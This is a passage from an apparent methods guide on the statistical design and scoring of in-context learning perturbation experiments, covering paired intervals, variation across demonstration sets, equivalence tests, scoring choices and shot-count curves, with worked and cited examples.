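The result depends on how many answers changed. If 60 had turned wrong and 45 right, accuracy would again fall from 80% to 77%, but the paired interval would be 3 ± 4.0. Readers can't work out these two counts from the accuracies, so Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, advise reporting both. The McNemar test uses only these counts. For 20 and 5, its statistic is (20 − 5)²/(20 + 5) = 9, giving a p-value of about 0.003. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour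 the mid-p variant, which gives almost the same answer here.

The interval can be wrong if queries come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because queries in the same group are not independent. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a model's score. The interval can also be needlessly wide if the model samples its words at random, because its answers may then vary from run to run. Miller advises averaging several answers per question, or using the probabilities of the answers where the task allows it. He warns against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

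### Several sets and several orders

The interval of 3 ± 1.9 covers the chance involved in choosing queries, but only for one set of demonstrations in one order. Another set might lose 8 points or gain 2. To find out, the experimenter repeats the paired comparison with several sets, each in several orders. In this invented continuation, each entry is the accuracy lost to the perturbation on the same 500 queries, and the first is the result from above:

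| Accuracy lost (points) | First order | Second order | Third order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Set B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Set C | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Set D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The orders are drawn afresh for each set, so the entries in a column have nothing special in common. With P orders per set, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{order}} = \text{average variance within a set}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{set}} = \text{variance of the set means} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{P}$$

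The average variance within a set is 2.5, which is a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The variance of the set means is 10.7. Subtracting 2.5/3 from this leaves 9.8, or a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the effect of this perturbation depends more on the set than on the order.

The mean loss is still 3 points, but its standard error must come from the four set means, because three orders of the same demonstrations are not independent tests. That standard error is √(10.7/4) ≈ 1.6 points. With only four sets, the t-distribution multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 3 ± 5.2, which includes zero. Treating the twelve entries as independent would give 3 ± 2.1 and wrongly make the loss look significant.

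Adding sets reduces the standard error more than adding orders does. If the same twelve comparisons were spread over twelve sets, with one order each, the expected standard error would be √((9.8 + 2.5)/12) ≈ 1.0 and the interval would be about ± 2.2. But with only one order per set, the experimenter can't separate the effect of order from that of the set. Using two orders per set makes this possible while still covering many sets.

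These intervals allow for new demonstrations but not for new queries, since every comparison uses the same 500. To include both, the experimenter also averages the loss on each query over all the comparisons and measures how much these averages vary. With M sets and n queries,

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2_{\text{sets}}}{M} + \frac{s^2_{\text{queries}}}{n}}$$

where s²_sets is the variance of the set means and s²_queries the variance of the query averages. The formula slightly overstates the error because it counts some leftover noise twice. If the second term contributed a standard error of 0.7 points, the interval for twelve sets would widen from ± 2.2 to about ± 2.7. Adding sets can't reduce this second part below the variation that comes from the queries themselves.

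Averaging doesn't reduce error from choices that stay the same throughout, such as the model or the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends presenting the main estimate alongside how the result changes under different choices.

Another useful check is to run the whole procedure on a comparison with no true effect, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model. In a test of labels, the experimenter could compare the original prompts with the same prompts after putting their demonstrations in new random orders. If the analysis often finds a significant average loss in this comparison, its intervals are too narrow.

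### Showing that a loss is negligible

Suppose another perturbation turns 15 of the 500 answers wrong and 10 right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3, so the difference is not significant. The perturbation may still have an effect, because a loss of nearly 3 points would also fit the data. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

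No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would be of interest. One test checks whether the loss is smaller than the margin, and the other checks whether any gain is smaller than the margin. If each test uses a 5% level, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Here that interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the two prompts are equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

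Since the verdict can depend on the margin, the experimenter has to fix it before seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares variants of a language model, found 5 of 10 pairs of variants equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all 10 with a margin of 0.03. Some researchers instead calculate the smallest margin their data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but describes the results only as bounds on the size of an effect, not as evidence of equivalence.

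A sensible margin depends on how much the demonstrations raise the zero-shot score. A 2-point loss is a tenth of a 20-point gain but a third of a 6-point gain. Someone deciding whether to pay annotators for correct labels could set the margin at the largest loss they would accept to save that money.

A difference can also be both statistically significant and negligible. In *NOLLI* (2026), four models scored significantly differently on matched English and Korean puzzles, but the differences were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. The 3-point loss in the earlier example has a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.6, so it would also be significant but negligible with a margin of 5 points.

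The experimenter can work out beforehand how many queries the test needs. For a paired comparison of n queries in which a share ρ of the results change between right and wrong, Zhuang and colleagues give the smallest loss that a test at the 5% level has at least an 80% chance of detecting as approximately

$$2.8\sqrt{\rho/n}$$

If 5% of results change across 500 queries, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect is 2.8 points. Detecting a 2-point loss would take 980 queries. Showing equivalence within a margin of 2 points would take about 1,070 queries for an 80% chance of success if the true loss is zero.

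Those numbers apply to a single set of demonstrations. With the twelve sets in the earlier example, variation between sets alone would make the 90% interval about ± 1.8 points, however many queries there were. The average loss would then have to be within 0.2 points of zero to show equivalence with a margin of 2 points, so the experimenter would need more sets.

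## Choosing a score and an effect size

The intervals and margins above used accuracy as the score. Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right, so it can miss a change that another score would detect. It can also show a change caused by the scoring rather than the model.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and log-likelihood

Suppose a sentiment test has four queries, and a perturbation changes the probability the model gives each gold label. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are rescaled to add up to 1.

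| Probability of the gold label | Original prompt | Perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Query 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Query 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Query 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is 75% with both prompts, because the same three gold labels stay above 0.5. The average log-likelihood,

$$\text{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid D, x_i)$$

falls from −0.32 to −0.65. A model that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 every time would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so by this measure the perturbed prompt is hardly better than guessing. A loss of 0.32 means that the typical probability of the gold label has shrunk by a factor of e^−0.32, or about 0.72.

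Macro-F1 differs from accuracy when the classes are unequal. For each class, F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's answers with that label that are right) and recall R (the share of that class that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. The two scores can move in opposite directions. In the full results of *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy on a set of 87 comments about race from 78.2% to 61.4%, while its macro-F1 rose from 43.9 to 45.9. A model that gives every comment the more common label gets the same scores as GPT-NeoX did with correct demonstrations, 78.2% and 43.9. GPT-NeoX was therefore not telling the two kinds of comment apart with correct demonstrations, and the 17-point fall in accuracy can't be a loss of that ability. Macro-F1 is also sensitive to single answers here, because only 19 of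 the comments belong to the rarer class and each one moves that class's recall by 5 points.

### Random labels scored in two ways

Min and colleagues, who found that random labels do little harm, used accuracy and macro-F1. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* repeats the experiment and also measures log-likelihood, using nine classification datasets and models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers averaged the results across 500 randomly drawn sets of demonstrations. They drew the random labels from the training data so that common labels stayed common, which avoids much of the trouble with label frequencies on unbalanced datasets.

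The table gives some of the losses, with standard errors, for prompts containing as many demonstrations as the model could take in. AG News consists of news items on four topics, and RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Model and dataset | Demonstrations | Accuracy lost (points) | Log-likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 140 | 28.4 ± 2.1 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
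| Llama 2 70B, SST-2 | 140 | 34.8 ± 2.3 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| Falcon 7B, SST-2 | 67 | 6.8 ± 1.6 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct, SST-2 | 67 | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, SST-2 | 67 | 6.8 ± 1.4 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Llama 2 7B, AG News | 45 | 13.4 ± 2.2 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B, AG News | 45 | 24.4 ± 2.1 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B, RTE | 28 | 4.0 ± 2.4 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B, RTE | 28 | 14.0 ± 2.0 | 0.22 ± 0.02 |

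When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered its log-likelihood significantly. According to the paper, this damage can be hard to see in accuracy, which is true of the smaller Falcon models but not of Llama 2. On SST-2, Falcon 7B Instruct lost only 3.6 points of accuracy, 2.6 standard errors from zero, while its loss of log-likelihood was roughly 13 standard errors from zero. Llama 2 lost between 20 and 46 points of accuracy on SST-2 and on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences.

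The paper offers four reasons why Min and colleagues reached a different conclusion:

1. They did not use probabilistic scores, which react more strongly to random labels.
2. They used 16 demonstrations throughout, and the effect of random labels grows with more.
3. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
4. On some of their tasks, performance may have been close to guessing, where random labels have less effect.

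The large accuracy losses for Llama 2 suggest that the choice of score was not the main reason. The effect of model size is also hard to separate from the effect of starting close to guessing. On SST-2, Llama 2 lost 0.42 in accuracy at 7 billion parameters and only slightly more, 0.51, at 70 billion. On a set of paired medical questions it lost 0.03 and 0.29, but the smaller models did little or no better than guessing on tasks of that kind, so their accuracy could not fall much. A large loss does not always require many demonstrations or a very large model, since GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost almost 37 points on SST-2 with 16 demonstrations.

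### What a fall in log-likelihood means

The entropy of the predictions (how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) rose when the labels were random. This is a sensible response, since any learner that detected the noise would become less confident. A capable model might also detect that the answers in the prompt are random and imitate that randomness. In both cases the labels affect the model's probabilities, but its answer to a particular query may stay the same. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand whether "output" means the answer or its probability. Only the answer matters for a classifier that always acts on the top label, but the probability matters too if a person reviews every case in which the model's confidence is below 0.9.

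A few queries can dominate the average log-probability, because the logarithm has no lower limit. If the probability of one gold label out of 100 drops from 0.9 to 0.001, the average falls by 0.068, as much as if all 100 probabilities had shrunk by about 7%. The median change is also worth checking.

The experimenter also has to measure the right token. Falcon's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, assigns one number to "positive" after a space and another to "positive" without one. In the running prompt, the label in each demonstration follows a space, so the experimenter has to look up the version with the space and end the query at "Sentiment:" without a trailing space. A trailing space would become an extra token that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. For labels that take more than one token, the team used only the first, which works if no two labels start with the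 same token.

### A slope and a ratio

The two measures of effect size in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* compare the influence of labels across datasets and models. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to performance y against the percentage s of correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Across 17 datasets, the slope averaged 0.309 under direct scoring, so each additional percentage point of correct labels raised accuracy by about 0.3 points on average. The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

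These are the accuracies on SST-2 to which such a line would be fitted, with the slope that the averages give:

| Correct labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (accuracy, %) | 49.4 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 75.8 | 90.3 | 0.38 |
| GPT-NeoX (accuracy, %) | 70.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 0.17 |

The line fits GPT-NeoX badly. Its accuracy dropped by 17.5 points as the share of correct labels went from 100% to 50% and then did not change, whereas a slope of 0.17 implies a loss of 8.5 points in each half. The flat half matters because, with two classes, 0% correct means that every label is flipped. A model that adopted the reversed rule would keep losing accuracy as the share of correct labels fell below 50%, and would have the steepest slope of all, although it would be using the labels well. The slope alone can't distinguish such a model from one that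 wrong labels merely disrupt, so a plot of all five points is more useful.

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) compares the loss from random labels with the gain from correct demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

The paper then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose accuracy is 80% with gold labels and 74% with random ones. The ratio then depends on the zero-shot score:

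| Zero-shot accuracy | Gold minus random | Gold minus zero-shot | Ratio | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 76% | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 82% | 6 | −2 | −3.00 | 0 |

With a zero-shot accuracy of 60%, the ratio is easy to interpret: random labels remove 30% of the gain. At 76%, they remove the whole gain and leave the model 2 points below its zero-shot accuracy, but clipping hides this further loss. At 82%, even correctly labeled demonstrations lower accuracy, so there is no gain to measure against. The ratio is then clipped to 0, which makes the labels appear to have no effect even though randomizing them lowers accuracy by 6 points.

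Both problems occur in the paper's results. GPT-J's accuracies on SST-2 give a ratio of (90.3 − 53.6)/(90.3 − 75.5) ≈ 2.48, which clipping reduces to 1. On the hate-speech dataset, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's score by almost 14 points, but its zero-shot score was higher than its score with gold labels, so the clipped ratio is 0.

Clipping also distorts averages. If random labels had no effect on any dataset in a group, the numerator would still be positive on about half of the datasets by chance and negative on the rest. Clipping turns the negative ratios into zeros and keeps the positive ones, so the average is above zero. Publishing the three accuracies and the loss in points is safer, with an unclipped ratio added only where the confidence interval for the gain in the denominator is well above zero.

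### Scores with no room to fall

A floor effect can make a perturbation look harmless, because a model that is already guessing can't do much worse when its demonstrations get worse. On the paired medical questions, GPT-J scored 50.9% with correct labels, 50.4% with random ones and 49.5% with no demonstrations. With two equally common classes, these are all guessing scores, so the half-point loss isn't evidence that random labels are harmless. The ratio of 0.40 looks meaningful, but the score with correct labels alone had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also found that, across its datasets, models generally struggled to do the task at all where the slope was below 0.1.

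The floor depends on both the score and the dataset. On the hate-speech data, always giving the common label yields an accuracy of 89.5% but a macro-F1 of only 47.2. For log-likelihood, the corresponding guess gives each class its frequency p_c as a probability every time and scores

$$\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Log-likelihood can fall below this value without limit because it penalises confident errors heavily. If a model's score starts at this value, a drop shows only that the model has become more confident in its guesses.

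*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* handles the problem by excluding combinations in which the model with correct labels does not significantly beat guessing. The paper describes adding 1.645 standard errors to the model's score before comparing it with the baseline, but that would include models that score slightly below the baseline. The test should subtract the standard errors instead.

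### What an average over datasets hides

Datasets on which a model already scores at the floor reduce the average effect. Random labels lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by an average of 16 points over all nine datasets, but by almost 26 points on the five that involve classifying single texts and by 4 on the four that involve comparing two sentences. The overall average is not close to that of either group, and adding more sentence-pair tasks would have made labels seem less important without any change in the model.

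Gains and losses can also cancel out when scores are averaged across datasets. On a set of tweets about atheism, GPT-NeoX scored 53.9% with no demonstrations and 26.2% with correct ones. Including that dataset in an average reduces the apparent benefit of demonstrations, and with it the apparent harm from damaging them.

The method of averaging also matters for ratios. Suppose a perturbation removes 1 point of a 2-point gain on one dataset and 4 points of a 40-point gain on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.30. Adding up the points first gives 5/42, or 0.12. Averaging the ratios gives both gains equal weight, although the 2-point gain is far more likely to be noise. A table or plot with one entry per dataset avoids this choice.

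### Choosing the answer that counts

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to score multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood. Symbol scoring shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Hybrid scoring also shows all the options but compares the length-adjusted probabilities of their full text. Cloze scoring makes the same comparison but shows the question with only one option at a time. Small changes to the format or the scoring moved some of the 11 models by up to eight places in a ranking on MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions.

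If the model instead writes its answer freely, a program or another model has to decide what the answer was. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods on seven models and six benchmarks, wording each prompt with 12 different templates. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, it scored the four open models both by the log-likelihood of the options and by having the model write an answer, which a second model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across the templates of 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with Gemini as the judge.

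Log-likelihood scoring gave Gemma 2 an accuracy of between 25%, which is chance level with four options, and 90%, depending on the template. The wording of the templates may explain this range. One includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural next token after the prompt is "I". The probabilities of the option letters at that point may have little to do with the option the model would go on to name. Demonstrations usually prevent this problem by showing where the answer goes, but a perturbation that damages their format could bring it back. The resulting drop in accuracy would then look like a loss of ability.

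The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, though only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On the MATH benchmark, a parser that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. So a judge is not always necessary, and a well-designed parser is cheaper and easier to reproduce. In the multiple-choice comparison, the model writes out an answer only in the judged condition, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the writing and how much from the judging.

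### Whether a lenient judge could hide a difference

A judge that accepted every answer would produce a standard deviation of zero. To see how much leniency matters, let A be the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1 - r)A + f(1 - A)$$

If a judge accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, and these rates are the same for both prompts, the measured difference between the prompts is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − f. With f at 10% and r at 2%, a 10-point loss would shrink to 8.8 points. A judge would have to accept almost every answer to shrink a true standard deviation of 28 points to half a point.

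The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* makes that very unlikely for ARC-Challenge. Three students graded 600 answers from each of the six benchmarks (50 questions with 12 templates each). Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. It was 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, but the students' agreement with one another was about as low there (0.69). The check covered one model per benchmark.

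The students' grades also show that average accuracy can stay stable while the verdicts on individual questions change. On GPQA, only 52% of the sampled questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. For nearly half of the GPQA questions, whether the answer was right could depend on the template, but average accuracy varied little because changes in both directions largely cancelled out. These reversals are part of the result in a test of reliance, which concerns changes in the output for particular queries.

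In a perturbation test, a judge that is more lenient in one condition than another is a greater danger than one that is equally lenient in both. Suppose the true accuracy is 80%, and a perturbed prompt leads to vaguer answers, so the judge accepts 15% of the wrong ones instead of 5%. This adds 2 points to the perturbed score and could hide a real loss of about that size. To check for unequal leniency, a person can grade a random sample of answers from each condition without knowing which prompt produced them.

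### Scoring errors in current evaluations

These problems persist in newer models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Switching between log-probability scoring and generated answers changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. Changing the answer-extraction program also changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

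The typical error is therefore modest, but many perturbation effects are only 2 or 3 points. An error that is the same for both prompts mostly cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. The risk comes from errors that depend on the prompt. In one benchmark, the software stopped the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded an empty answer. Correcting this and the related settings raised the score by 85.9 points. A perturbation that led a model to start with a line break would cause a similarly large drop, even if the model did not rely on the perturbed text to answer the question.

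The experimenter also needs a rule for scoring outputs that contain no recognisable answer. Suppose the original prompt gives 80 right answers out of 100, while the perturbed prompt gives 72 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 10 outputs with no recognisable answer. Accuracy falls to 72% if those 10 count as wrong, but stays at 80% if they are excluded. The write-up should report how many such outputs each condition produced.

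Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new scoring rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which changes something earlier and runs the model again. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the scoring rule exactly, because the outputs are identical. Anyone who has kept the raw outputs of a perturbation test can apply a second parser or judge to them and see whether the loss remains.

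### Measuring change without a correct answer

Some tasks have no single correct answer, and even where one exists, accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a prompt gets the same score as one that gives a different wrong answer each time, and so the spread in accuracy that FormatSpread measures would be zero for both. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that compares probabilities instead. For N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, let yⱼ be the response to version xⱼ and Lⱼ its length in tokens. The index is

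$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

For each question, POSIX computes a value ψ, which measures how much the probability of each response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. The POSIX score for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions. Suppose a model answers "negative" to both the original and the perturbed prompt, with probability 0.55 for one and 0.40 for the other. Then ψ = ln(0.55/0.40) ≈ 0.32, although the answer has not changed.

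Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to eight open models. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU without demonstrations, it was 1.11 when they changed the template, 0.11 when they changed the wording and 0.09 when they added spelling errors. A value of 1.11 means that the probability typically changed by a factor of 3 per token. With open-ended instructions, rewording had a larger effect than changing the template (0.25 compared with 0.15). Adding even one demonstration almost always lowered the index.

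POSIX is meant for versions of a prompt that have the same purpose, where any change in the model's behavior is unwelcome. Random or flipped labels are different, because a model that learns from its prompt should respond to them. The index also ignores the direction of a change, so it rises equally whether a perturbation makes the right answer more or less likely. It works better as a supplement to accuracy or log-likelihood than as a replacement.

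Both POSIX and log-likelihood require token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. The experimenter can instead ask each question several times and record the share of correct answers, but this is less precise. With 20 samples and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.09. If none of the answers is correct, the estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so it is better to average the shares than their logarithms.

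Sampling also suits models that reason before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the final answer, so the answer's probability given that reasoning may be close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Repeated sampling also captures the variation in the reasoning.

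## Repeating the test at different shot counts

Many of the label tests above used a single shot count, often 16. The effect of a perturbation can depend strongly on the number of demonstrations, so a result at k = 4 may not hold at k = 64.

### Two curves from zero-shot upward

In an invented test, an experimenter measures accuracy with gold and random labels at five shot counts:

| Accuracy (%) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
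|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 70 | 74 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Random labels | 70 | 73 | 80 | 82 | 74 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

At k = 4, demonstrations with random labels add 10 of the 12 points that intact ones add, but at k = 64 they add 4 of 20. Someone who tested only k = 4 would therefore conclude that correct labels hardly matter.

Both curves start from the same score, since there are no examples to perturb at k = 0. If they don't, the two conditions differ in something else, such as the queries or the instruction. Doubling k each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) puts most of the points where the curves usually bend. The experimenter should also plot the loss as a separate curve with paired intervals, and plot log-likelihood where token probabilities are available. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* found that accuracy on SST-2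 levelled off quickly with gold labels while log-likelihood kept improving.

A claim that the loss grows with k needs its own test. A significant loss at k = 64 and a non-significant one at k = 4 do not establish growth, because the loss at k = 4 may simply be less precise. If L(k) is the accuracy lost at shot count k, the quantity to test is

$$L(64) - L(4)$$

which is 14 points in the example. The experimenter calculates it separately for each set of demonstrations and derives the interval from the variation between sets.

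### Small and widening gaps under random labels

Min and colleagues repeated their random-label test with different numbers of demonstrations (k) on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification at k = 4, where the drop was 4.4 points. They attributed this larger drop to high variance with so few demonstrations. Scores rose little beyond k = 8 with either correct or random labels. They suggest that extra demonstrations mainly help a learner work out which inputs go with which labels, and that a few are enough to convey the format, the label words and the kind of input.

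However, they ran this test on only two combinations of model and scoring method: MetaICL with channel scoring for classification, and GPT-J with direct scoring for multiple choice. Both had kept over 90% of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong. They did not repeat the test for GPT-J on classification, where wrong labels had lowered performance by nearly 10 points. The small, steady loss they found is therefore weak evidence about models that rely more on the pairing of inputs and labels.

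The experiments in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* covered every shot count from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt, and the gap between gold and random labels widened as demonstrations were added. With random labels, log-likelihood eventually fell as the prompt grew. Accuracy fell more often for the LLaMA and Llama 2 models than for Falcon, in some cases almost to the guessing level. For the small Falcon models, log-likelihood sometimes rose with more randomly labelled demonstrations, probably because they still helped the models recognise the task. Gold labels raised it further, so there was still a gap, but one that can't be seen from the random-label results alone.

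### Every shot count from one pass

Running a separate prompt for every shot count would be expensive. The researchers avoided this by using predictions that a language model makes anyway. When a model of this kind processes a prompt, it computes a probability distribution for every token given the tokens before it. The distributions at the label positions are therefore predictions with a growing number of demonstrations:

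$$P(y_1 \mid x_1), \quad P(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2), \quad \ldots, \quad P(y_N \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{N-1}, y_{N-1}, x_N)$$

In the running prompt, the model predicts the label of the review about the superb cast after seeing no demonstrations, the "two hours of my life" review after one, and the "warm, funny film" review after two. The query about stale jokes gives the prediction at k = 3. At each label position, the experimenter keeps only the probabilities of the permitted labels and rescales them to add up to 1. For 140 shot counts, separate prompts would contain about 70 times as much text as a single prompt covering them all.

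The method also works with perturbed labels. Each prediction comes before the label in the prompt, so the experimenter can compare it with the gold label even if a random label follows. The gold and random versions of a prompt contain the same inputs in the same order, so the comparison at each shot count is paired.

However, each pass supplies only one query per shot count, and the query changes from one count to the next, so one unusually hard review would look like a dip in the curve. The researchers averaged over 500 random draws for their random-label test, which leaves a standard error of 1.3 points at 90% accuracy. They also smoothed the plotted curves over five neighbouring shot counts. The method also requires probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, and it does not suit tasks in which the model must write out its reasoning before answering.

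### A plateau under flipped labels

With flipped labels, the researchers scored answers against the flipped label, so following the new rule perfectly would score 100%. A model that is already good at the task starts far below 50% and climbs with more demonstrations. The large models plotted climbed well above the guessing level, but their predictions remained less certain than with gold labels, and the curves flattened before reaching the gold-label level. At the largest shot count on SST-2, flipping raised the entropy of the predictions by 0.52 for Llama 2 7B and by 0.17 for Llama 2 70B. The maximum entropy for two labels is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

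They also put an instruction before the demonstrations, such as "negative means positive and positive means negative". This sometimes helped with few demonstrations but not with many. They conclude that preferences from pre-training have a permanent effect that demonstrations cannot overcome.

The formula that Marinescu and colleagues proposed helps explain what a plateau would mean. Suppose a model's prior odds for a review are 9 to 1 in favour of the usual label. If every demonstration added evidence, enough of them would outweigh this preference, and the flipped label's probability would approach 1. If the evidence stopped growing at odds of 50 to 1, the model would give the demonstrated label a probability of 0.998 when it matched the usual meaning (450 to 1) but only 0.85 when it didn't (50 to 9). The preference would then have a lasting effect even though the model followed the flipped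 rule. The plateau is therefore evidence of a limit on what these models extract from demonstrations, at least in prompts short enough for them to take in. Applying this conclusion to thousands of demonstrations or to newer models would be an extrapolation.

Later results are mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning alone still did very poorly with flipped yes-or-no answers, while further training on the flipped examples worked much better. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on sorting online texts into benign and illicit promotion. Swapped labels gave a lower F1 than the original labels below 16 demonstrations, but about the same or slightly higher from 32 onwards. F1 can recover fully while the model remains less confident, so this result does not contradict the plateau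 in entropy.

In the same study, abstract labels also caught up with meaningful names on the two-class task, but with 13 classes they stayed behind at every shot count. Comparing the tasks at equal shot counts is not quite fair, because 32 demonstrations provide 16 per class with two classes but only about 2.5 per class with 13. Providing 16 per class for 13 classes would take 208 demonstrations.

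### Changing the rule partway through the prompt

The experiments so far used one labelling rule throughout each prompt. To find out whether position matters, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* mixed two rules within a prompt. One version had N demonstrations with gold labels followed by N with flipped labels. Another reversed the order, and a third alternated between the two rules. After 2N demonstrations, all three prompts contained equal evidence for each rule.

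If position made no difference, the predictions at that point would be the same. The researchers tested only combinations of task and model in which the model could learn flipped labels well, and the predictions differed significantly in almost all of them. Predictions tended to follow whichever rule came last, and began to shift as soon as the rule changed. This bias towards the more recent rule for assigning labels differs from the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues described, in which a model repeats the labels near the end of the prompt. It is not necessarily a fault, because a learner who notices that a rule has changed has good reason to follow the new one.

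Anyone who perturbs only some of the demonstrations needs to control where the perturbed ones appear in the prompt. Eight flipped demonstrations next to the query may do far more damage than the same eight at the start of a prompt with 32. If the experimenter always perturbs the first eight, the damage may shrink as the number of demonstrations grows simply because more intact demonstrations separate the flipped ones from the query.

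### What else changes with the shot count

Adding demonstrations changes several other things that could affect the loss:

| What changes | Example | One way to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64 reviews take up about eight times as much text as 8 | Add irrelevant text to the shorter prompts |
| Distance from the query | 7 demonstrations follow the first one at k = 8, and 63 at k = 64 | Keep the perturbed demonstrations the same number of places from the query |
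| Coverage of the label space | With 151 labels, 50 demonstrations show about 28% of them and 500 show 96% | List every label in an instruction |
| Number of perturbed demonstrations | 25% means 2 out of 8 but 16 out of 64 | Also perturb the same number at every k |
| Chance variation in random labels | With two classes, the share of correct labels has a standard deviation of 25 points at k = 4 and 4 points at k = 128 | Fix the number of correct labels |

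The figures for coverage assume C equally common labels and random selection. The expected share of labels that appear at least once is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{k}$$

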